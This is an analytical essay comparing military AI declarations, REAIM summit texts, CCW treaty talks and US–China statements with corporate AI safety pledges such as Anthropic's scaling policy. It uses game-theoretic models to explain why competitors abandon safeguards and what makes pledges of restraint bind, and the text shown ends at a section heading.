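# Military AI Declarations and Corporate AI Safety Pledges as Models for Coordinated Restraint

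## The problem both kinds of promise try to solve

Military AI declarations are public statements by governments about how their armed forces will develop and use artificial intelligence. In corporate AI safety pledges, companies publicly commit to test their models, or hold them back, before those models can do serious harm. The main examples of both kinds date from 2023 onward, and nearly all are voluntary.

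Military AI declarations and corporate AI safety pledges come from different sources and mostly cover different subjects, but they face the same problem. Both ask for restraint, which here means keeping a safeguard, such as human approval or safety testing, even though a competitor could gain an advantage by dropping it. A commander who waits for an officer to approve a strike may lose to one who does not wait. Similarly, a company that spends two months testing a model may lose customers to one that spends two weeks. Someone drafting a commitment in one field can therefore look to the other for a coordination template, a type of agreement whose form could hold several competitors to the same restraint.

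### Why a party that values oversight may still drop it

This can happen even when everyone cares about safety. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, told a defence forum in December 2023 that he cared a lot about the law of armed conflict, and that the task was to hold people accountable for what AI does. In the same session, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he argued that time is the critical factor on the battlefield: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person tells it to. Kendall would have kept people watching the AI, but he thought that anyone who tried to intervene would lose.

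By 2026 the same reasoning had reached the US military's guidance on choosing targets. Bloomberg News reviewed a revision that the military had approved in April but not published, and NDTV carried the findings in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions systems in which AI initiates and humans monitor. It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future.

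The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls its defence department, wrote in its AI strategy of 9 January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend. The Secretary of War listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and ordered a board to meet monthly, with authority to waive any non-statutory requirement.

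In the military case, competition is wearing away a practice rather than a legal rule, which makes the erosion easier because nobody has to repeal anything. Breaking Defense (2024) pointed out that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force, and that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

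The company example is Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2023 it published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this framework tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

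The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen, which means it loosened its promise before facing that pressure.

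Anthropic (2026) cited competition as only part of the reason for the change, though a company explaining its own retreat has a reason to blame its rivals. It also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that government action on safety had moved slowly. The announcement also gives evidence that a company can adopt some safeguards alone. Anthropic had applied one set on its own, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. It expected trouble with later safeguards, some of which might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The temptation to drop a safeguard depends on how much it costs, so inexpensive safeguards may not need an agreement.

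### The same choice in numbers

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safeguard or cut it. The illustrative figures below show how good each outcome is for each party, counting everything that party cares about, including the chance of an accident. A's figure comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

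If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by cutting. Cutting is better by 1 in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way. Both therefore cut and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by restraining.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners "dominates" restraint, meaning that it gives each side a better outcome whatever the other side does. A bare promise doesn't solve the problem, because even if B believes A's promise to restrain, B still prefers the 4 it gets from cutting corners to the 3 it gets from restraint.

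In at least one market, a company that restrained itself alone has received something close to the payoff of 0. In March 2026 SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic's defence work after the company refused to allow its models to power fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Pentagon official in the story, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms.

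*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives this shape of competition from a formula for national security, U = m − ψm′, where m is a country's own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number expressing how much the rivalry matters. A country that slows down to make its systems safer lowers m while m′ keeps growing, so its security falls. When both countries reason this way, each pushes its safety effort towards the lowest viable level. The derivation is sound, but most of the conclusion is built into the formula, which has no term for an accident. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that strategic defeat looks immediate and loss of control looks distant. That may well describe how governments think, but it does not show that they are right to think this way.

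The table also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual cutting, 3 against 1, which may not hold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 each if both develop safely. No single round is a dilemma, because the players are jointly better off unsafe. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, as the risk of disaster accumulates. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff only when the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent.

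The 13 per cent threshold comes from that game's settings, but any real race has some threshold. Two governments that both put the risk below it have no use for a pledge of restraint, however well drafted. Much of the disagreement over slowing AI down is about whether the risk exceeds it.

### When a believed promise is enough

If the payoff for cutting alone falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, cutting no longer dominates. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by cutting. If B cuts, A still does better by cutting, which yields 1 instead of 0. Each party now wants to do whatever the other does, so only doubt about B keeps A from restraining. A promise from B that A believes removes that doubt. This situation is usually called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

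A does not need to be certain that B will restrain. Let q be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1 from cutting, so restraint is the better choice once q exceeds one half. With the original payoff of 4, cutting would be better by 1 for every value of q.

The payoff of 4 for winning might really be 2, most obviously because the winner may be unable to control what it has built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing and pausing on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and allows for the harms of winning to outweigh the benefits. The model's variables are the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled system would do, and the uncertainty about the technology. The paper builds on work by Katzke and Futerman and separate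 work by Young, all of whom argue that the race is already a trust dilemma because racing maximises the danger of great-power war and of losing control.

The argument is strongest for a system whose failure would hurt its owner as badly as anyone else. It is much weaker for an armed drone that sometimes hits the wrong building, because the harm falls mostly on other people and the owner keeps the military advantage. In that case, the payoff may stay near 4.

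The two games can also occur together. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, includes a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival state. The minister does best by accelerating while the rival keeps to the limit, which makes the case a prisoner's dilemma. The benchmark classes the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are its designers' judgments, not measurements of real payoffs, but they suggest that two companies might be able to agree on how to test even if they can't agree on how fast to build.

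Anthropic now makes a promise that fits the stag hunt. It promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This particular commitment does not bind Anthropic if even one of those competitors falls short, or if Anthropic lacks strong evidence about one that meets the standard.

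### What detection and loss add

If cutting alone really is worth 4, something has to bring the figure down. Let p be the probability that someone detects a breach, and L the loss that the party in breach then suffers, in the same units as the payoffs. Cutting alone is now worth 4 − pL on average. Restraint pays when 4 − pL ≤ 3, so pL must be at least 1. (At exactly 1 the party is indifferent.)

With L = 2, p must be at least 0.5, while with L = 10, 0.1 is enough. With L = 0.5, cutting is still worth 3.5 even if detection is certain. With L = 0, even perfect detection changes nothing, because a breach has no consequence. A very large L also has no effect if p is zero.

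In the toy example, L roughly measures bindingness and p roughly measures verifiability. Bindingness is how far a promise obliges the party that made it, in law or through what that party would lose by breaking it. Verifiability is how reliably others could tell whether the party is keeping the promise. Because L and p are multiplied, a promise needs both to work, so a treaty about software that no outsider can examine fails, as does a transparent pledge that its maker can abandon without losing anything.

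The loss can come from retaliation instead of a court. If A and B face the same choice again next year, B can answer a breach by cutting as well, and A then gets 1 that year instead of 3. This loss of 2 is enough if B would notice the breach at least half the time. But the threat works only if the choice recurs. A party that expects its breach to win a permanent, decisive lead has little to fear from retaliation, which makes a race towards very powerful AI harder to restrain than an ordinary trade dispute.

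Observers also sometimes accuse a party that kept its word. If they do so with probability f, restraint is worth only 3 − fL, and the condition becomes (p − f)L ≥ 1. With L = 2 and f = 0.2, p must be at least 0.7. A drafter who wants heavy penalties therefore also needs good evidence, or the penalties will discourage honest parties from restraint.

The 1 on the right-hand side of the condition is the temptation, 4 minus 3. If competition intensifies and raises the payoff from cutting alone to 6, pL must reach 3, so a loss of 2 will not deter anyone even if detection is certain. A promise that was strong enough when signed can therefore fail later even if its wording stays the same.

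### What kind of promise these texts are

A treaty binds its parties under international law. A political commitment is a public promise by a state that creates no such obligation, and the states that back it are called endorsing states rather than parties. A state that breaks this kind of promise can still suffer considerable losses, but they come from non-legal consequences such as angry allies or a rival's response.

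A document's name does not settle whether it is legally binding. In US practice, a "memorandum of understanding" may be binding, and so may a text that uses "will" where a treaty would use "shall". A United Nations report prepared for the International Law Commission, which works on codifying international law, treats the distinction between treaties and non-binding agreements as the first substantive issue in its study of the subject. This classification does not cover companies, because a political commitment is by definition an act of a state.

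A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. For example, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The accompanying talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after its preferred term for AI, will take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

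On the day of the announcement, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. His remarks did not contradict the agreement. A hotline can raise q, each side's confidence that the other is not about to do something reckless, and in a trust dilemma that might be all the rivals need. But a hotline does not change the payoff for cutting alone, which a government that believes it is a year ahead may put well above 4.

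Strictly, arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, but people also use the term loosely for any measure between rivals that lowers the risk of war. The military AI texts compared here are arms control only in the loose sense, because they set no numerical limits on autonomous weapons or the computing power behind them. Inspectors therefore couldn't check compliance by counting either one.

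### The instruments and five questions to put to them

| Date | Instrument | Who promises | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague | States | Responsible military use of AI |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | The United States, later other endorsing states | Safeguards for military AI |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, first version | Anthropic | Safeguards tied to model capabilities |
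| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | AI companies | Published safety frameworks |
| September 2024 | REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | States | Principles for military AI |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | The United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | REAIM summit text, A Coruña | States | Putting the earlier principles into practice |
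| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | Separate lists of what it will do alone and what the industry should do |
| September 2026 | US–China incident channel and dialogue | The United States and China | Communication about AI incidents |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US technology companies | Internal controls and outside auditors |

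(REAIM is a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain.)

A reader who must judge one of these texts, or write the next one, can put the same five questions to each.

1. What does it promise? A state can break a promise that a person will approve every nuclear launch. It is much harder to break a promise to take appropriate care, and for that reason such a promise restrains less.
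2. What would a breach cost the party that committed it? The answer is an estimate of L, and it should name who would impose the loss.
3. Would anyone outside see the breach? This is p, and timing matters as well as probability, because a discovery that comes after the rival has won deters nobody.
4. How has the promise held? The informative cases are those in which keeping it had become expensive. Years of compliance with a promise that nobody was tempted to break are weak evidence.
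5. What is worth copying? Wording moves easily from one field to another. The source of the loss may not, if it was a particular court, or a rival with the power to retaliate.

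## What states have promised about military AI

The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), published in the American Journal of International Law on 30 October, still listed no endorsing states. The US government had meanwhile been negotiating the wording with other governments, and on 1 November Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised text.

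### The Political Declaration, clause by clause

The February text had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems printed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November text has ten measures, lettered A to J, followed by six undertakings. It is available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

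| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | A: ensure that military organisations adopt and implement "these principles" |
| Law | Take "effective steps", such as legal reviews, so that forces use AI only in line with international law | B: take "appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; also consider how AI could protect civilians |
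| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control over all actions critical to a decision on nuclear use | No clause |
| Senior officials | Oversee all high-consequence military AI | C: "effectively and appropriately" oversee high-consequence military AI |
| Bias | Take "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | D: take "proactive steps" to do so |
| Care | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: "appropriate care" |
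| Auditing | Auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | F: the same items, transparent to and auditable by the state's own relevant defence personnel |
| Training | Users and approvers understand what a system can and cannot do | G: the same, and they guard against automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily) |
| Purpose | Explicit, well-defined uses | H: unchanged |
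| Testing | Rigorous testing over the whole life cycle, with monitoring of systems that keep learning | I: the same, with monitoring as one possible method |
| Failures | Build systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them | J: "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
| Further talks | Continue discussions, including about exports | Moved to the undertakings, without exports |

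The United States dropped the nuclear clause, which had been a central part of its February proposal. According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, many of the governments being courted disliked the clause because they thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. The resistance thus came from states without nuclear weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, give the same explanation but cite Depp, so the account rests on one analyst. Dropping the clause did not change US policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained a similar commitment.

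Depp regards the other changes as improvements or as trivial, but some seem to weaken the text. In February, states were to build systems that people could switch off, but by November the off switch was only one example of an appropriate safeguard. The measure on care also no longer included the phrase about human judgment. Depp considers the new auditing language a stronger commitment because it covers transparency as well as auditability. But Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the measure is not meant to let anyone outside a state's defence establishment do the auditing. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the text. The February wording did not specify who would do the auditing.

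All ten measures use "should". "Must" appears only where the text restates that military AI has to comply with international law, a requirement that existed before any state endorsed the text. Six of the ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately".

Steene and Jenks defend these qualifiers. Testing should be "appropriate", they argue, because a failure in one system may be far more consequential than in another. The measure on bias covers only "unintended" bias because an army may, for example, want a promotion tool to favour air-defence officers. It aims to "minimise" bias because nobody can eliminate it.

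The broad definition of AI makes some vagueness hard to avoid. In the Declaration, AI "may be understood" as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, including making predictions and generating recommendations. Steene and Jenks list payroll, recruiting and intelligence analysis among the uses it covers, as well as weapons. A rule that has to fit both a payroll program and a missile can hardly specify how many months of testing are enough. But each state decides for itself what is appropriate, so a state in a hurry can decide that very little testing is enough. Firmer rules would probably require a narrower definition or separate rules for weapons.

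None of the measures requires a person to approve a strike, so no endorsing state has promised to keep a human in the loop, the safeguard that Frank Kendall thought would lose a war. The closest provisions are a line in the preamble about use "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and the training in measure G. A force could follow all ten measures and still field a weapon that selects and attacks targets unaided, as long as senior officials oversaw its development, it was tested, and its commanders understood it and remained accountable. The drafters evidently expected such weapons, since Steene and Jenks illustrate measure C with the senior reviews that the Pentagon requires before it develops or fields autonomous weapons.

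After the measures, the declaration lists what endorsing states "will" do. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. They will also support other efforts at responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and recruit more states. (Depp writes that the promise of continued discussion was abandoned, but it is the fourth item on this list. The reference to exports was dropped instead.) "Will" is firmer than "should", but it adds little to a measure such as E, which a state can meet by ensuring that its personnel take as much care as the state thinks appropriate.

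### Who endorsed it, and where it stands now

Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the declaration by 13 November 2023, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The total rose to 54 by the following March and 58 by the end of 2024. More than half were European when Depp reviewed the list in March 2024, but it also included Libya and the Dominican Republic. China, India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, had not joined. Norway and the Philippines were also missing, which Depp thought was a practical problem because the United States may want to operate autonomous systems alongside its allies or from their territory.

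The promised talks began in March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and the endorsing states planned three working groups: one on testing and the ability of humans to override a system, one on training and documentation, and one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias.

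The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Just Security mentions no withdrawal, and the text and its endorsements remain, but the United States, which wrote the text, no longer convenes the other states. The Trump administration has also moved away from related policies. In June 2026 the President replaced the Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as a burden on American adoption of AI. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes an overall shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position, with competition against China as a reason for both.

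The Declaration had critics from the start. *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*, by experts at the Arms Control Association, welcomed it as a signal in February 2023 but judged it an inadequate answer to the risks of autonomous weapons. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, called it an attempt to undermine one. The suspicion had some basis, because the United States opposed a binding agreement and was promoting non-binding guidance in its place. But the Declaration covers intelligence analysis, planning and logistics, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not, so a state could consistently want both.

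### The three REAIM texts

The REAIM summits are a separate process, which the Netherlands began and South Korea joined as co-host. They also draw a wider audience, with companies, universities and campaign groups attending alongside governments.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
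| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 on a later list | No | No |

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, and in most of them the signatories recognise, stress, welcome or invite something. They invite states to develop national frameworks for responsible military AI, but they don't set a date or say what a framework should contain. Point 6 is the nearest to a promise. In it, the signatories "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. Responsibility can be assigned after the event, so this does not require anyone to approve a decision beforehand. In point 12, they reiterate the importance of human oversight while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", and militaries give those same limitations as the reason for reducing oversight.

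Point 8 is unusually frank about the competitive problem. A state that adopts AI too slowly may be at a military disadvantage, and one that adopts it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. In response, the signatories propose to exchange lessons about reducing risk.

China and the United States both endorsed the Call to Action, according to the list of 57 names published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023). A Reuters report from February 2023, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, also said that both countries had signed. But a later Reuters report, which Dawn printed as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), described the endorsers at the first two summits as around 60 nations "excluding China". It seems to have confused the two summits, since China's refusal came at the second,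 in Seoul. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the Call to Action, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

The Seoul Blueprint for Action went further and set out 20 actions. According to Palayer and Bruun's summary, the endorsing states looked beyond weapons to decision support (software that helps commanders plan or choose targets), cyber operations and information operations. They accepted principles such as "appropriate human involvement" and the ability to explain and trace what a system produces. They also stressed that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

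China, India and Israel took part in the Seoul summit but did not endorse its Blueprint. According to Just Security, China, one of the most important nuclear-armed states, objected mainly to the language on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Similar language had been removed from the Political Declaration to satisfy states without nuclear weapons. Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping joined President Biden in Lima in affirming human control over nuclear use, so China's objection may have been more to the forum or the wording than to the principle.

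Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, and its organisers wanted to turn principles into practice. The Spanish foreign ministry's *REAIM Pathways to Action* is the most practical of the three texts. It recommends audit trails and incident reporting throughout a system's life, and training before operational use. It suggests that each government appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also recommends voluntary confidence-building measures between states, including visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. One paragraph mentions that artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence, might arrive faster than methods for checking it.

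The wording weakens much of this. All the recommendations follow an opening line in which the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to carry them out. Even "conduct legal reviews" is therefore formally an invitation, although many states have a legal duty to conduct them anyway. Several of the verbs are weaker still, with states invited to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. Decision-support systems should support human judgment and not replace it, but the degree of human involvement need only be "appropriate" to the context, the function and the people concerned. A military that removed a human approval step could plausibly argue that it had followed this recommendation.

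An expert commission set up after the first summit made five core recommendations, but RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds only two of them in the Pathways. The missing three are a binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

Even so, fewer states endorsed it. Only 35 of the 85 attending did so on 5 February. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45. Compared with the Dutch list from 2023, that list has 12 new states, including Pakistan and Ukraine, but lacks 24 of the original 57. Besides China and the United States, the missing states include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia. Neither list includes states' reasons, and more names may still be added, but these countries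 have an obvious reason to fear restraining themselves alone.

### Why the United States and China refused in 2026

The Reuters report in Dawn contains no official explanation from either government. Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" over responsible limits. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised the process, said some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. These comments are about the attending countries in general, so they only partly explain the two refusals that mattered most.

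The United States' votes at the United Nations are better evidence of its position. In December 2024, 159 states, including the United States, voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. In October 2025, the United States voted against a successor resolution. Its delegation argued that the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American warfighters, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Although the delegation was not speaking about the Pathways, it was objecting to international norm-setting on military AI in general, so softer drafting in A Coruña would probably not have won American support.

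China's reasons are less clear. Its objection in Seoul cannot explain its refusal in A Coruña, because the Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons. In 2023 it recommended working through the UN, and it may still prefer that. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul. They suggest that other governments were reluctant to commit to principles that a great power might later oppose. If they are right, the American and Chinese refusals also reduced support among other states.

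### The track that could produce a treaty

Of these processes, only the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could end in binding rules. This 1981 treaty restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, and its parties can add a protocol on a new type of weapon. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and since 2017 in a group of governmental experts. Most of these states would describe an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human intervention, but the parties have never agreed on that description. Russia and Türkiye have insisted on a definition before any talk of regulation.

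Support has grown for prohibiting some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest. Nearly all states accept that a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war is already illegal, but they disagree about what else to prohibit. Pakistan and Austria, among others, wanted to prohibit weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace to a responsible person, and the United States objected. Pakistan, New Zealand and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to confine autonomous weapons to areas without civilians and to prohibit their use against people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom replied that legality depends on the context.

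The experts' mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, so the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November had to decide what came next. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the United States and Russia opposed one and that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any state can block a decision, so the majority could not outvote the objectors. If the majority had insisted on its own wording, there would probably have been no new mandate. The objectors could accept more work as long as it did not commit them to a treaty. After five days the conference agreed on a verb that both sides could accept, which RTS reported as "develop" and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave as "elaborate". The experts now have two years, until late 2028, to produce an instrument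 and recommend what legal force it should have. According to Anews, a binding protocol is one of the options.

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The conference's Swiss president emphasised that the parties had agreed to begin drafting after more than ten years of discussion. Under the previous mandate, the experts were to formulate only "elements of an instrument", so this is some progress. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the director of Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate" while armies were already using the technology. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline the experts will miss by at least two years even if they succeed. A binding protocol would also need consensus, so the two governments that opposed a binding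 mandate could block it.

The General Assembly can get around that rule because it decides by vote. Austria brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons there in 2023. In 2026, a month before the Geneva conference, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a text calling for negotiations on an instrument. Just Security had predicted loud demands for a treaty through the Assembly if the CCW mandate fell short. States have moved other subjects to new forums before. They negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in separate conferences, and the nuclear ban treaty in the General Assembly.

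The United States and Russia would be free to stay out of a treaty made that way. A resolution can pass without any commitment from the states it concerns most. Mexico's 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems passed, although every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The drafters of a military AI agreement have to choose between wording that the major powers will accept and wording that most states want. Negotiating in the CCW keeps the major powers involved but lets them weaken the text. An open declaration can be as strong as its drafters like, but the states whose support it most needs may refuse to endorse it, as China did in Seoul.

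### What a state would have to do differently

The Political Declaration required almost nothing new of the United States when it was written. Depp describes the February draft as a restatement of principles from existing US policy documents. The measure on bias, for example, comes from an ethical principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. NATO had a nearly identical principle, so the Declaration required little new of America's European allies either. The promise to obey international law adds no new obligation for any state.

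A state with no policy on military AI would have more to do. To follow the Declaration, it would have to write principles, put senior officials in charge of high-risk systems, train the systems' users and test the systems throughout their life cycles. The Pathways would add audit trails, incident reports and an official responsible for military AI. Each of these takes money and time, and a government that adopted them all would run a more careful programme than before. Depp worried that most endorsers would be states that already agreed, in which case the text would record a norm without changing anyone's behaviour.

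Time is also the only thing an endorsing state gives up to its rivals. Proper testing may delay a system by some months, and the state can shorten that delay by deciding that less testing is appropriate. None of the endorsed texts prohibits a weapon, or a use of one, that the law of war permits.

Some proposals in Geneva would require a state to give up an option that its adversary might keep. One would bar autonomous weapons from attacking people, and another would bar their use near civilians. States have argued over these limits for years, and the new mandate does not oblige them to accept either.

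## What the United States and China have said about human control

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text in February 2026, but their presidents have discussed human control. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding about military AI in Shenzhen two years later, but neither government has put it in writing.

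### The Lima sentence

In its 16 November 2024 summary of a meeting between Biden and Xi, the White House reported that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It said they had also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's own summary of the meeting included the same nuclear commitment.

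The wording is cautious because the leaders affirm a need without quite promising to meet it. The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already keep people in control. The sentence does not mention AI, although the paragraph around it does.

The decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a series of steps. Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles, analysts and software judge whether the attack is real, officers prepare options, and a leader chooses one. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, so both governments could automate every earlier step without violating it.

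Suppose a warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president makes the decision personally, which satisfies the sentence, but human control also requires the information and time to refuse. Here the president has bad information and little time. Software that ranks targeting options raises the same problem, because it can leave out the option a careful officer would have recommended.

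Delegation in a crisis is harder to classify. A leader who fears losing contact with the armed forces might authorise commanders to launch, which the sentence permits because commanders are human. The leader might instead switch on a system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the capital. A person would then have decided, but hours before the launch and without knowing the circumstances. The sentence does not settle whether that counts as human control.

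The sentence does not cover conventional weapons, for which the leaders offered only the general remark about prudence. This gap also affects nuclear risk, because an autonomous drone that attacked an early-warning radar by mistake could start the kind of crisis in which a leader has ten minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### Why they started there

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a good place to begin, according to the White House transcript. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, but he saw a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on almost anything in either field.

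He also kept expectations low. He described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He would not predict further steps. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would implement the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not."

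Another reporter asked about China's refusal two months earlier to join the Seoul text on military AI. Sullivan would not say why Beijing had changed its position. He said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had when their presidents met at Woodside, California, in 2023.

### Earlier pledges and the UN vote

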